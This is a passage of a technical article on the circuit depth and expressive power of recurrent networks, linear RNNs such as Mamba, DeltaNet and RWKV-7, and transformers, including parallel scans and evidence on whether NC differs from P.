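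A path that repeats no node uses at most $m$ edges, so $m + 1$ copies are enough. The new instance is only polynomially longer than the old one, even in unary. Merrill and colleagues describe the translation as a first-order reduction, but a weaker property is enough for the depth bound. Circuits of depth $O(\log n)$ can sort the edges and write them out, which adds too little depth to affect the bound.

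### The assumption behind the second logarithm

Suppose the counter network had circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$, meaning that the depth divided by $\log^2 n$ tends to zero as $n$ grows. As before, circuits are uniform, have polynomial size and use two-input gates. Then every problem in L would also have circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$, because it could use the same circuits after a translation. The translation raises the input length to at most $n^c$, which multiplies $\log^2 n$ by at most the constant $c^2$.

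The assumption is therefore that some problem in L has no circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$. If it holds, the counter network has no such circuits either. Nobody knows how to derive this assumption from NC ≠ P, or NC ≠ P from this assumption.

Merrill and colleagues' Corollary 4 concludes that the network requires depth $\Omega(\log^2 n)$, meaning at least a fixed multiple of $\log^2 n$ at every sufficiently large length. This is slightly stronger than the argument supports. The argument shows that the depth is not $o(\log^2 n)$, so it exceeds $\varepsilon \log^2 n$ at infinitely many lengths, for some $\varepsilon > 0$ that may depend on the circuit family. The depth could still be small at many other lengths. However, the hard lengths couldn't be isolated, because one can pad a short instance with unused edges, so a shallow circuit for length $n^2$ would also handle length $n$.

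To support the assumption, Merrill and colleagues cite the complexity theorist Eric Allender, who notes that whether any L-complete problem has circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$ is a longstanding open problem. This is weaker support than a positive reason to think such circuits are impossible. Someone who doubts the assumption can make the milder one that L differs from $\mathrm{NC}^1$. The same reduction then shows that the counter network has no circuits of depth $O(\log n)$, but it does not rule out circuits of depth $\log^{1.5} n$.

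Computational Complexity's *Complexity and Lean* (2026) reports that OpenAI has posted a proof of L = RL = BPL in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. This makes the assumption a little easier to satisfy than it looked, because it is now enough that some problem in BPL, the randomised version of L, has no circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$. But the recent AI results on L don't settle whether the assumption holds. The theorem is about memory and randomness, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* lists no result on the circuit depth of L.

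We are far from being able to prove the bound without any assumption. A simple counting argument shows that almost all functions of $n$ bits need depth proportional to $n$, as Bathie and Williams (2023) explain, but it doesn't identify a particular function that does. They write that it is open whether any function with circuits of size $s$ needs depth greater than a constant times $\log s$. The best proved lower bound for explicit functions is $(3 - o(1)) \log n$. According to *Quantum precomputation* (2025), this bound has not improved for over 30 years, since Johan Håstad's work on the size of formulas. Copying every shared gate turns a circuit of depth $k$ into a formula with at most $2^k$ inputs, so a function that needs formulas of size about $n^3$ needs depth of about $3 \log_2 n$. For a million inputs, that is about 60 layers, while $\log_2^2 n$ is about 400.

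### Constant precision makes the network a finite automaton

With a fixed number of bits per entry, the network is a finite automaton, and a tournament can combine the transition tables for its tokens. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) treats fixed precision as the natural assumption for RNNs. If the whole state has $b$ bits, the automaton has at most $2^b$ states.

A small example shows how to run an automaton in parallel even when rounding spoils the arithmetic. Suppose the state is 0, 1 or 2. Token $a$ adds 1, except that 2 is the largest number available, so 2 stays 2. Token $b$ sets the state to 0. Write each token as a table that lists the new state for the old states 0, 1 and 2 in turn:

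$$a = (1, 2, 2), \qquad b = (0, 0, 0).$$

For the input $a, a, b, a$, one circuit combines the first two tokens and gets $(2,2,2)$, while another combines the last two and gets $(1,1,1)$. Combining these gives $(1,1,1)$, so the network ends in state 1 from any starting state. If it starts in state 0 and reads one token at a time, it goes through states 1, 2, 0 and 1.

Capped addition isn't associative in general. With a cap of 2, $(2+1)-1$ is 1 but $2+(1-1)$ is 2. Composing tables is always associative, because each table contains its token's full effect, including rounding.

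Combining two tables means looking up each of the $2^b$ entries of the first in the second. With two-input gates, one lookup among $2^b$ entries takes about $b$ layers, and all of them can happen at once. A tournament over $n$ tokens has $\log_2 n$ rounds, so the depth is about

$$b \log_2 n.$$

For constant $b$ the depth is $O(\log n)$, and the size is polynomial because the tables don't grow with $n$. A network with constant precision is therefore in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, whether or not $\mathrm{NC} = \mathrm{P}$.

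The same construction also works for log precision. If $b = c \log_2 n$, the tables have $n^c$ entries and the depth is about $c \log_2^2 n$, which gives the $O(\log^2 n)$ bound without going through L. Filling in the first tables takes $O(\log n)$ depth, since the circuit can apply $f$ to all the states in parallel. For $R$, whose state gains bits with every token, the tables have exponentially many entries, so the method fails.

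For a network of constant width, the bounds are as follows.

| Precision | Depth that always suffices | Depth that some network needs | Assumption for the lower bound |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| polynomial | $O(n \log n)$ | not $O(\log^k n)$ for any $k$ | NC ≠ P |
| logarithmic | $O(\log^2 n)$ | not $o(\log^2 n)$ | some problem in L has no circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$ |
| constant | $O(\log n)$ | at least $\log_2 n$ | none |

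The last lower bound needs no assumption because it applies to any network whose answer depends on every token, such as one that computes parity.

### Which regime fits a deployed model?

Strictly speaking, every deployed model has constant precision, but a state of 1,000 values with 16 bits each would require tables with $2^{16000}$ entries, which nobody could build. On any one input, the sequential network visits only one state per token. The tournament has to cover every possible state because it combines later tokens before their starting state has been computed. It is also deep, since a million tokens require 20 rounds of 16,000 layers, or 320,000 layers in total. If the whole state were one 16-bit number, each table would have 65,536 entries and occupy 128 kilobytes, which is feasible.

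Log precision doesn't give a usable circuit for the larger state either, because the tables are the same. Writing $2^{16000}$ as roughly $n^{800}$, where $n$ is an input length of a million tokens, doesn't make it smaller.

The lower bounds are more informative, because they depend on what the network can do with its bits, such as whether a 16-bit network can count far enough to follow a path through a graph. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* (2018) compares recurrent designs that have finite precision and take one step per token. A simple RNN with a squashing function, which keeps every value between fixed limits, is finite-state. The GRU, which uses gates to control how much of the state changes, is also finite-state. ReLU networks and the LSTM, an older gated design, can keep adding to a value, so they behave much like counter machines.

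A counter with a fixed number of bits has a limit that depends on the number format. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, a counter that goes up by 1 gets stuck at 256, because 257 rounds back to 256. In ordinary 32-bit floating point, the counter is exact up to about 16.8 million, more than enough for a million tokens.

A 16-bit network can also spread a counter over several entries. Three entries, each holding a digit from 0 to 127, are enough to count past two million. The important quantity is the number of bits in the whole state. *When Does Tool Use Increase the Expressive Power of Finite-Precision Recurrent Models?* (2026) points out that at fixed precision, this is a constant times the number of entries. A designer can therefore make up for low precision by adding entries to the state.

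By the same method, a state of 1,000 entries can imitate $R$ on short inputs. It could store two stacks of 400 symbols each, one symbol per entry, and use the other 200 entries for the finite control. Pushing or popping would shift a stack by one entry. The network could follow a two-stack machine exactly for at least 400 steps, and for longer if the stacks stayed short, using only a few bits per number.

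A deployed model has a finite state and a finite context, so we can ask up to what input length a given construction works. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025) examines whether transformers of fixed depth can solve problems at practical context lengths that they can't solve at unlimited length. For the recurrent network with 1,000 entries, the answer depends on the construction. At a few hundred tokens, the state can hold about as much as the input, so polynomial precision describes the network better. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry about 17 million bits, roughly a thousand times what the state can hold. Log precision is the better description at that length, because the network can still count tokens and remember positions but can't store the input.

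## Why do linear recurrent networks have shallow circuits?

A circuit can combine the effects of any finite automaton's tokens in pairs, round by round, but the tables it uses grow exponentially with the number of bits in the state. In a linear RNN, one matrix and one vector describe the combined effect of any number of tokens, so the circuit stays small even when the state has many bits. Linear RNNs therefore have shallow circuits whether or not NC equals P.

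### The parallel scan

Suppose first that the state is a single number and the update is $h_t = a_t h_{t-1} + b_t$. Each step is then a pair $(a_t, b_t)$. Doing step 1 and then step 2 gives

$$a_2(a_1 h + b_1) + b_2 = (a_2 a_1)\,h + (a_2 b_1 + b_2),$$

so the two steps merge into one step of the same form, with the pair $(a_2 a_1,\; a_2 b_1 + b_2)$. The merged pair doesn't depend on $h$. A circuit can compute it before it has worked out the state in which the two steps begin.

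For example, let $h_0 = 1$ and take the eight steps

$$(2,1),\ (1,3),\ (-1,2),\ (2,0),\ (1,-1),\ (-1,4),\ (2,1),\ (1,-2).$$

One at a time, they give the states 3, 6, −4, −8, −9, 13, 27 and 25. The tournament merges neighbours instead:

| Round | Pairs after the round |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | (2, 4), (−2, 4), (−1, 5), (2, −1) |
| 2 | (−4, −4), (−2, 9) |
| 3 | (8, 17) |

Applying the last pair to $h_0 = 1$ gives $8 + 17 = 25$, as before.

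A network usually needs all the states, because it produces an output at every token. The circuit can compute the other states from the same merged pairs. For the state after step 6, it merges (−4, −4), which covers steps 1 to 4, with (−1, 5), which covers steps 5 and 6. The result is (4, 9), so the state is $4 + 9 = 13$. Computing all eight states this way, which is called a parallel scan, takes 12 merges instead of seven, still in three rounds. Ladner and Fischer (1980) proved in *Parallel Prefix Computation* that for any $n$, a circuit with fewer than $4n$ merges can compute all $n$ results in $\lceil \log_2 n \rceil$ rounds.

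The method is older than its use in neural networks. *A Parallel Algorithm for the Efficient Solution of a General Class of Recurrence Equations* (Kogge and Stone, 1973) described a version for early parallel computers. Ladner and Fischer applied their version to binary addition, where the carry into each column depends on the column before. A column generates a carry ($g = 1$) if both of its bits are 1, and passes on an incoming carry ($p = 1$) if exactly one of them is. The carry out of the column is $g$ OR ($p$ AND $c$), where $c$ is the incoming carry. This is a linear step with AND in place of multiplication and OR in place of addition, so the same merging rule works. Their circuit adds two $n$-bit numbers in depth $2\lceil \log_2 n \rceil + 2$, which is 14 layers for 64-bit numbers.

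When the state is a vector of $d$ numbers, $a_t$ becomes a matrix $A_t$ and $b_t$ becomes a vector, and the merged pair is $(A_2 A_1,\; A_2 b_1 + b_2)$. This pair contains $d^2 + d$ numbers, however many steps it covers. The scan has to multiply matrices together, which the sequential network never does. *Advancing Regular Language Reasoning in Linear Recurrent Neural Networks* (2023) lists the matrices for a scan of length eight, and the third round needs products of four, such as $A_7A_6A_5A_4$. For dense matrices, these products add a lot of arithmetic, which circuit depth doesn't measure. *Parallelizing Linear Recurrent Neural Nets Over Sequence Length* (2017), an early application of the scan to recurrent networks, limits the extra arithmetic by using only diagonal matrices.

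### Why most nonlinear steps don't merge

The scan can regroup the steps because function composition is associative. Composition is associative for nonlinear functions too, but *A Unifying Framework for Parallelizing Sequential Models with Linear Dynamical Systems* (2025) explains that there isn't one scan for every recurrence because the circuit also has to store the merged function. *Parallelizing Nonlinear RNNs*, an online chapter, calls the additional property needed closure, meaning that merging two linear steps gives another linear step, while merging two nonlinear steps may give a function more complicated than either.

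The tent map is a standard example. On numbers from 0 to 1 it is $T(h) = 2h$ up to $h = 1/2$ and $T(h) = 2 - 2h$ after that, so its graph goes up in one straight piece and down in another. Two ReLU units can compute it, since

$$T(h) = 2\max(h, 0) - 4\max(h - \tfrac12,\, 0).$$

Applying $T$ twice gives a graph that goes up and down twice and has four pieces. Each further step doubles the number of pieces, so $k$ merged steps have $2^k$. A list of the pieces for 30 steps would have more than a billion entries.

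However, this doesn't make the tent map inherently sequential. Write $h$ in binary. If the first digit is 0, $T$ shifts the digits one place to the left. If it is 1, $T$ shifts them and then subtracts the result from 1. Two subtractions cancel, and after $k$ steps the $k$-th digit of $h$ alone determines whether a subtraction remains. If that digit is 0, the result is the fractional part of $2^k h$, and if it is 1, the result is 1 minus that fractional part. For $h = 13/16$, or 0.1101 in binary, two steps give 3/8 and then 3/4. The shortcut gives the same answer, because $4h = 3.25$, the second digit is 1, and $1 - 0.25 = 0.75$. Given enough digits of $h$, a very shallow circuit can compute a million steps this way.

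A growing list of pieces therefore rules out only one way of storing the merged step. Ruling out every way requires the argument used for $R$, the network that solves a P-complete problem. If $R$'s merged steps had polynomial-length descriptions that circuits of polylogarithmic depth could merge, a tournament would solve that problem in polylogarithmic depth, and NC would equal P.

Some nonlinear steps do merge. Consider a one-number state with the update $h \mapsto \max(ah + b, 0)$, where $a \geq 0$ and both $a$ and $b$ may change from token to token. Suppose the steps so far have merged into $\max(Ah + B, C)$. Multiplying two numbers by $a \geq 0$ never makes the smaller one overtake the larger, so the next step gives

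$$\max\big(a\max(Ah+B,\,C) + b,\; 0\big) = \max\big(aA\,h + aB + b,\; \max(aC + b,\, 0)\big).$$

Composing two steps of the form $\max(Ah + B, C)$, with $A \ge 0$, gives another function of that form with new values of $A$, $B$ and $C$. For example, $\max(2h - 3, 0)$ followed by $\max(h + 1, 0)$ is $\max(2h - 2, 1)$. A further step $\max(3h - 9, 0)$ turns that into $\max(6h - 15, 0)$. Three numbers are therefore enough to describe any block of consecutive steps, and two blocks combine by the same rule, so a parallel scan can compute the recurrence.

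If $a$ can be negative, the lower limit $C$ may become an upper limit. A form with both limits covers this case, so a scan can compute every ReLU RNN whose state is a single number. Kogge and Stone's method also covers several nonlinear problems. A form with two limits is generally not enough when the state has several entries that interact, because each new entry is a weighted combination of old ones, and a sum of maxima is not usually a single maximum. For example, $\max(h,0) + \max(h-1,0)$ has three pieces with slopes 0, 1 and 2, so no linear function with an upper and a lower limit can match it.

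### The degree of the state

The difference also shows in the degree of the final state, written as a polynomial. After $n$ steps of a linear RNN, the state is a sum of terms such as $A_n A_{n-1} \cdots A_2\, b_1$. Each term is a product of at most $n + 1$ factors, counting the starting state, so the degree is at most $n + 1$. The recurrence $h_t = h_{t-1}^2$ gives $h_0^{2^n}$, which has degree $2^n$. After 20 steps that is over a million, compared with at most 21 for the linear network.

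Degree gives a lower bound on depth without relying on any conjecture, but only for arithmetic circuits, whose gates add, subtract and multiply numbers. A multiplication gate at most doubles the degree and an addition gate doesn't raise it, so a circuit of depth $k$ can only compute polynomials of degree at most $2^k$. An arithmetic circuit for $h_0^{2^n}$ therefore needs depth at least $n$. Boolean circuits can avoid this bound because they only have to answer a yes-or-no question about the result. For example, a Boolean circuit can decide whether $h_0^{2^n} > 1$ by checking whether $|h_0| > 1$.

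Valiant, Skyum, Berkowitz and Rackoff proved in 1983 that, in the other direction, a polynomial of low degree with a small arithmetic circuit also has a shallow one. This is the older result behind the depth reduction for VP, and it too needs no conjecture. An earlier conference version, *Fast parallel computation of polynomials using few processors* (1981), gives the bound for a polynomial of degree $d$ that takes $C$ sequential steps. Parallel hardware of size polynomial in $C$ and $d$ can compute it in

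$$O\big((\log d)(\log C + \log d)\big)$$

steps. If $d$ is about $n$ and $C$ is polynomial in $n$, this is $O(\log^2 n)$. For a linear RNN the scan does better. Its matrices have a fixed size, so each merge takes a constant number of arithmetic layers, and the whole computation takes $O(\log n)$.

### From arithmetic gates to Boolean gates

An arithmetic gate processes an entire number in one step, however long it is, but a Boolean circuit must operate on individual bits. When the scan multiplies $k$ matrices, the length of the entries grows roughly in proportion to $k$. Multiplying two numbers with polynomially many bits takes $O(\log n)$ depth with two-input Boolean gates. The scan has $\log_2 n$ rounds, so the total depth is $O(\log^2 n)$, no better than the bound for log-precision nonlinear RNNs.

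To get a better bound, Merrill and colleagues use the class $\mathrm{PNC}^1$. A problem is in this class if an arithmetic circuit of depth $O(\log n)$ over the whole numbers gives a positive output exactly when the answer is yes. Their Theorem 3 puts every linear RNN with rational numbers in $\mathrm{PNC}^1$. The proof first computes all the $A_t$ and $b_t$ from the tokens, in parallel, and then multiplies the matrices in a tournament. It stores each fraction as a numerator and a denominator, so one addition of fractions,

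$$\frac{s}{t} + \frac{u}{v} = \frac{sv + ut}{tv},$$

takes a few whole-number operations. Real models stack several recurrent layers, but each layer can finish for all positions before the next one starts. A fixed number of shallow circuits in a row is still shallow.

The remaining task is to turn such an arithmetic circuit into a Boolean one without adding $\log n$ depth for every gate. One way is to work with remainders. For example, $7 \cdot 8 + 5$ becomes $1 \cdot 2 + 2$ modulo 3, which leaves 1. It becomes $2 \cdot 3 + 0$ modulo 5, which also leaves 1, and $0 \cdot 1 + 5$ modulo 7, which leaves 5. By the Chinese remainder theorem, 61 is the only whole number from 0 to 104 that leaves these three remainders.

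With polynomially many small primes, the same trick works for numbers with polynomially many bits. Each remainder has only $O(\log n)$ bits, so each gate takes $O(\log\log n)$ depth. Converting the final remainders back to binary takes another $O(\log n)$, and the total is $O(\log n \log\log n)$. Merrill and colleagues cite a 1985 construction by Jung that applies the theorem recursively and brings the depth down to

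$$O(\log n \,\log^* n).$$

They also mention a paper from 2000 that places the underlying matrix problem in $\mathrm{NC}^1$, which would remove the last factor. That paper gives no proof, and they consider the statement inaccurate.

The function $\log^* n$ is the number of times one has to take the logarithm, starting from $n$, before the result is at most 1. With base 2, a context of 64K tokens gives

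$$65{,}536 \to 16 \to 4 \to 2 \to 1,$$

so $\log^* n = 4$. For a million tokens the values are about 19.9, 4.3, 2.1, 1.08 and 0.11, so $\log^* n = 5$. Merrill and colleagues put the overhead at 3 for this whole range and don't give their convention. Natural logarithms would produce exactly 3 at both ends. Base 2 with a stopping point of 2 instead of 1 would give 3 and 4.

The choice makes little difference, because $O$-notation hides constant factors and $\log^* n$ hardly grows. In base 2, $\log^* n$ stays at 5 until $n$ exceeds $2^{65536}$. The corresponding extra factor for log-precision nonlinear RNNs is $\log_2 n$, which is 16 to 20 at these lengths. Jung's recursion may have a large constant, so these figures compare only growth, and we can't use them to tell which circuit has fewer layers at a million tokens.

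### How much each design can compute

The bound covers every linear RNN, but what a particular network can do depends on which matrices $A_t$ it allows.

| Networks | Matrix $A_t$ | Class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| S4, Mamba | the same at every step, or diagonal | $\mathrm{TC}^0$ |
| permutation-diagonal | one non-zero entry at most in each column | $\mathrm{NC}^1$, including a complete problem |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | diagonal minus a product of two vectors | $\mathrm{PNC}^1$, including a complete problem |

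S4 and Mamba are earlier designs that use very simple matrices. Diagonal matrices don't mix the entries of the state, so multiplying $n$ of them only requires multiplying $n$ numbers in each of $d$ places. Circuits with majority gates can do this in constant depth. If the matrix never changes, the circuit only has to compute powers of one fixed matrix, which also takes constant depth. Merrill and colleagues take the $\mathrm{TC}^0$ bound for these designs from earlier work by Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal.

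The transition matrix of a permutation-diagonal network is the product of a matrix that moves entries around and a diagonal matrix that rescales them. Each column has at most one non-zero entry, and products of such matrices keep this property. To find a column of the product, a circuit therefore only has to compute the row and value of its non-zero entry. A finite automaton with $d$ states can track the row, and a circuit can simulate that automaton in logarithmic depth. The value is again a product of $n$ numbers, so the whole computation is in $\mathrm{NC}^1$. These networks can also simulate any finite automaton, so they can solve some problems that are complete for $\mathrm{NC}^1$.

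DeltaNet treats its state as a memory. For each token it erases the value stored under a key $k_t$ and writes a new one, and the matrix for the erasure is $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$. This family includes swaps. With $\beta = 1$ and $k = (1, -1)$,

$$I - kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

which exchanges two entries. *RWKV-7 "Goose" with Expressive Dynamic State Evolution* (2025) uses such swaps to show that RWKV-7, a design with a more flexible update of the same kind, can track the order of five objects as tokens exchange them. That problem is complete for $\mathrm{NC}^1$.

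These matrices can also add entries together, which lets RWKV-7 solve harder problems. Merrill and colleagues build a four-layer RWKV-7 network that solves their complete problem, which is to decide whether the top left entry of a product of $3 \times 3$ matrices is positive. The matrices have entries −1, 0 and 1, and the network reads one entry per token. Its last layer stores 18 entries, nine for the product so far and nine for the next product. At each token, RWKV-7 can overwrite one entry with a weighted sum of others. This is just enough, because each new matrix takes nine tokens and the new product has nine entries. The network runs one matrix behind the input and includes the last matrix when it computes its final output. The first three layers keep track of the position and the last 18 tokens, and look up which overwrite comes next.

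DeltaNet's matrices are symmetric, so it can't do an overwrite in one step. Merrill and colleagues build it from several smaller steps, and updating the nine-entry product takes 694 of them. The network therefore collects 78 matrices at a time, which arrive in 702 tokens, and applies their combined product while it reads the next 78. The lookup table depends on the last 1,404 tokens, each with three possible values, so it has to cover about $10^{670}$ cases. That number doesn't depend on $n$ and the theorem holds, but nobody could build this network. (One of the small steps also stretches the state by a factor of −3 in one direction, which models that normalise their keys don't allow. A version for them would have to shrink the whole state to compensate, which changes no signs.)

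The construction also needs long numbers. A million tokens encode about 111,000 matrices, and the entries of their product can be about 176,000 bits long. With log precision, a linear RNN is in a class that Merrill and colleagues place between $\mathrm{NC}^1$ and $\mathrm{PNC}^1$.

The classes in the table are upper limits, so a network may fail at easy problems inside them. Parity is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, but *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) cites a proof by Grazzi and colleagues that linear RNNs with finite precision can't compute it if their matrices have only positive eigenvalues. The natural solution is to multiply the state by −1 for every 1 in the input, so that its sign records the parity, but this requires a negative eigenvalue. DeltaNet can't compute parity if $\beta_t$ is restricted to values between 0 and 1, but it can if $\beta_t$ is allowed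 to go up to 2.

### Does a parallel model have to be a weaker one?

Transformers with log precision are also in $\mathrm{TC}^0$, as *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2022) proved. A transformer has a fixed number of layers and no recurrence along the sequence. In each layer, every position takes weighted averages over all positions of the previous layer. The only operations that involve $n$ numbers at once are sums, and majority gates can add $n$ numbers in constant depth.

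"The Parallelism Tradeoff: Limitations of Log-Precision Transformers" shows that constant-depth threshold circuits can simulate log-precision transformers, and speculates that any architecture as parallelisable as the transformer will have similar limits. Together with the results for recurrent networks, this gives a ranking of architectures by the problems they can solve, but every comparison in it depends on an unproved separation between complexity classes.

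| Can solve a problem | that these can't | if |
| --- | --- | --- |
| permutation-diagonal networks, DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | S4, Mamba, transformers | $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$ |
| DeltaNet, RWKV-7 | permutation-diagonal networks | $\mathrm{NC}^1 \neq \mathrm{PNC}^1$ |
| nonlinear RNNs with log precision | all linear RNNs | $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$ |
| nonlinear RNNs with polynomial precision | all linear RNNs | $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{P}$ |

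NC ≠ P implies only the last of these separations. For log-precision nonlinear RNNs, Merrill and colleagues' Corollary 6 assumes that L has no circuits of depth $O(\log n \log^* n)$, but the comparison with linear RNNs needs only the weaker assumption $\mathrm{PNC}^1 \neq \mathrm{L}$. If it holds, linear RNNs can't solve, even with polynomially many bits of precision, a graph problem that a nonlinear RNN solves with numbers of only about 21 bits for a million tokens.

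Whether the ranking supports the proposed tradeoff depends on what counts as parallelisable. If it means constant depth with majority gates, the tradeoff is true almost by definition, since every model of that kind is in $\mathrm{TC}^0$. But Merrill and colleagues now use logarithmic depth with two-input gates as their standard. Transformers and permutation-diagonal networks both have such circuits, but if $\mathrm{TC}^0 \neq \mathrm{NC}^1$, only the permutation-diagonal networks can solve $\mathrm{NC}^1$-complete problems. Transformers would then give up expressive power without reducing the order of depth. DeltaNet and RWKV-7 can do still more, with circuits deeper by a factor of $\log^* n$. The tradeoff is much steeper between linear and nonlinear RNNs, because the known circuits for log-precision nonlinear RNNs are deeper by a factor of $\log n$.

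Merrill and Sabharwal limit their result to exact answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a transformer may well solve a hard problem at short lengths. They also exclude models that read their own earlier outputs while generating text. They suggest that a transformer's limits could even be an advantage, if having fewer possible functions makes learning easier, but they had no evidence for this.

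## How good is the evidence that NC differs from P?

As of early December 2026, nobody has proved or refuted that NC differs from P. The assumption that some problem in L has no circuits of depth $o(\log^2 n)$ is also open. Even much weaker separations are unproved. For example, nobody has shown that NEXP, the class of problems whose yes answers have proofs that can be checked in exponential time, contains a problem outside $\mathrm{TC}^0$ when the circuit for each input length may be chosen separately. *Push the ACC0 lower-bound frontier below NQP*, an entry in a catalogue of open problems, listed this question as open in August 2026, and none of the later results described below settles it.

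Uniform NC is known to be smaller than PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with polynomially many bits of memory. A machine can evaluate a uniform circuit of depth $O(\log^k n)$ with $O(\log^k n)$ bits of memory by working back from the output gate, as in the proof that $\mathrm{NC}^1$ is inside L. Machines with polynomial memory can provably solve more problems than that. P lies between NC and PSPACE, so at least one of NC ≠ P and P ≠ PSPACE is true, but neither has been proved.

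### Fifty years without a fast parallel algorithm

The main evidence for NC ≠ P is that nobody has found a polylogarithmic-depth algorithm for any P-complete problem. The circuit value problem was proved P-complete in 1975, and a 1995 book by Raymond Greenlaw, James Hoover and Walter Ruzzo lists well over a hundred others. One is linear programming, which means finding the best solution to a set of linear inequalities and is widely used in industry. These problems all reduce to one another, so they amount to a single open question, but researchers from many fields have had reasons to work on it.

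There is some progress in the other direction, toward NC = P. If NC equals P, every polynomial-time computation needs only polylogarithmic memory. In 2025 Ryan Williams showed that a computation of $t$ steps needs only about $\sqrt{t \log t}$ memory, and the *OpenAI Math Collection* includes a simulation of one-tape machines that uses about $t^{2/5}$. For a trillion steps, $t^{2/5}$ is about 63,000, while $\log_2^2 t$, an example of a polylogarithmic bound, is about 1,600. The gap widens quickly as $t$ grows, and saving memory doesn't by itself give a small circuit.

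### Circuits without negation

In 1997 Ran Raz and Pierre McKenzie proved that the analogues of NC and P differ for monotone circuits, which have AND and OR gates but no NOT gates. They proved this using a P-complete problem whose input is a set of rules of the form "from $i$ and $j$, get $k$" for elements $1, \dots, m$. The problem is to decide whether the rules can produce element $m$ starting from element 1. This includes evaluating any monotone circuit, because an AND gate $k$ with inputs $i$ and $j$ becomes the rule $(i,j,k)$, and an OR gate becomes the two rules $(i,i,k)$ and $(j,j,k)$. Monotone circuits of polynomial size can solve the problem, but they need depth at least $N^{\varepsilon}$, where $N$ is the length of the input and $\varepsilon > 0$ is a constant.

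The proof uses a game due to Mauricio Karchmer and Avi Wigderson. Alice holds a set of rules for which the answer is yes, and Bob holds one for which it is no. They have to find a rule that Alice has and Bob lacks, while exchanging as few bits as possible. A monotone circuit of depth $k$ lets them do this with at most $k$ bits. They start at the output gate, whose value is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. At an OR gate, Alice names an incoming wire whose value is 1 for her, which must be 0 for Bob. At an AND gate, Bob names a wire whose value is 0 for him, which must be 1 for Alice. They continue until they reach an input that is 1 for Alice and 0 for Bob. So if the players must exchange many bits, the circuit must be deep.

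With NOT gates, the players can also win by finding a rule that Bob has and Alice lacks, which can make the game far easier. One example is perfect matching, the problem of deciding whether a graph's nodes can be divided into pairs so that an edge joins each pair. Raz and Wigderson proved that monotone circuits for this problem need depth proportional to $v$ on graphs with $v$ nodes. With NOT gates, polynomial-size circuits of depth $O(\log^2 v)$ are enough, at least if they can be built separately for each $v$. A large monotone depth bound can therefore hold for a problem that is easy to parallelise. Nobody knows how much NOT gates help with Raz and McKenzie's problem.

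### Parallel machines that can't read digits

In 1999, Ketan Mulmuley proved a different kind of restricted bound, for a model whose processors can add, multiply and compare whole numbers in a single step but cannot operate on individual bits. Minimum-cost flow, another P-complete problem, is the problem of finding the cheapest way to send goods through a network. Mulmuley showed that solving it on a network with $v$ nodes takes more than $\sqrt{v}/a$ steps in this model, for some constant $a$, even with $2^{\sqrt{v}/a}$ processors. Many of the standard parallel algorithms for algebra and graphs fit the model, so the bound rules out a wide range of approaches.

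The tent map, whose graph after $n$ steps has $2^n$ straight pieces, shows how such a bound arises. Suppose $p$ processors compute $n$ steps of the map in $t$ rounds, starting from a real number $h$. As in an arithmetic circuit, every value is a polynomial in $h$ of degree at most $2^t$, as long as the comparisons come out the same way. Such a polynomial changes sign at most $2^t$ times. The comparisons in one round therefore cut each interval of $h$ into at most $p\,2^t + 1$ parts, and after $t$ rounds there are at most $(p\,2^t+1)^t$ intervals. On each interval the output is a single polynomial, which can't follow a line around a corner. There must be at least as many intervals as pieces, so roughly

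$$t\,(t + \log_2 p) \geq n.$$

For 10,000 steps of the map and a million processors, this gives about 90 rounds. Without the $\sqrt{n}$ growth, a tournament would need 14.

But a very shallow Boolean circuit can compute the tent map by shifting the binary digits of $h$, which Mulmuley's processors cannot do. Mulmuley's proof relies on a similar count of pieces for flow problems, plus extra steps to handle integers of limited length. Nobody has found a similar digit shortcut for minimum-cost flow, but the proof doesn't rule one out.

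These two results make NC ≠ P more plausible because they show that some natural ways of parallelising a P-complete problem must fail. However, the operations these results leave out can remove almost all of the depth, as they do for perfect matching and the tent map.

### How far proofs about unrestricted circuits reach

The best depth bound for explicit functions, about $3\log_2 n$, comes from a bound of nearly $n^3$ on the size of formulas. According to *Break the cubic barrier for de Morgan formulas*, the record is a result by Avishay Tal that sharpens Håstad's, and stands at

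$$\Omega\!\left(\frac{n^3}{\log^2 n\,\log\log n}\right).$$

The hard function, due to Alexander Andreev, has two inputs of $n$ bits each. The first is the truth table of any function $g$ on $\log_2 n$ bits. The second is a grid with $\log_2 n$ rows. The hard function computes the parity bit of each row and outputs the value of $g$ on those bits.

Suppose $g$ needs a formula of size nearly $n$, and most of the grid is fixed at random, leaving a fraction $p$ of its bits free. Håstad proved that this shrinks a formula to about $p^2$ times its size. With $p$ around $1/n$, up to logarithmic factors, each row still has a free bit, so the shrunken formula can still compute $g$. The original formula must therefore have had size at least about $n \cdot n^2$. The first factor can't exceed $n$, because the truth table of $g$ has to fit in the input, and the second can't exceed $n^2$, because formulas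 for some functions shrink no faster than $p^2$. A bound beyond $n^3$ needs another method, and any function outside NC needs formulas larger than every polynomial.

Other proofs concern circuits of constant depth. In 2011 Williams proved that NEXP contains problems with no polynomial-size $\mathrm{ACC}^0$ circuits. $\mathrm{ACC}^0$ circuits have constant depth and use AND, OR and NOT gates with any number of inputs, plus gates that test whether the number of ones is divisible by a fixed $m$. The proof turns an algorithm into a lower bound. Williams first found a way to decide whether an $\mathrm{ACC}^0$ circuit ever outputs 1, slightly faster than by trying all $2^n$ inputs. Suppose every problem in NEXP had small $\mathrm{ACC}^0$ circuits. A small circuit could then describe the exponentially long proof of a yes answer, and a machine could guess this circuit and use the faster algorithm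 to check the proof for errors. Machines that can guess would then solve, in noticeably fewer steps, even the hardest problems that take them about $2^n$ steps. This contradicts a theorem that such machines can solve more problems when given more time.

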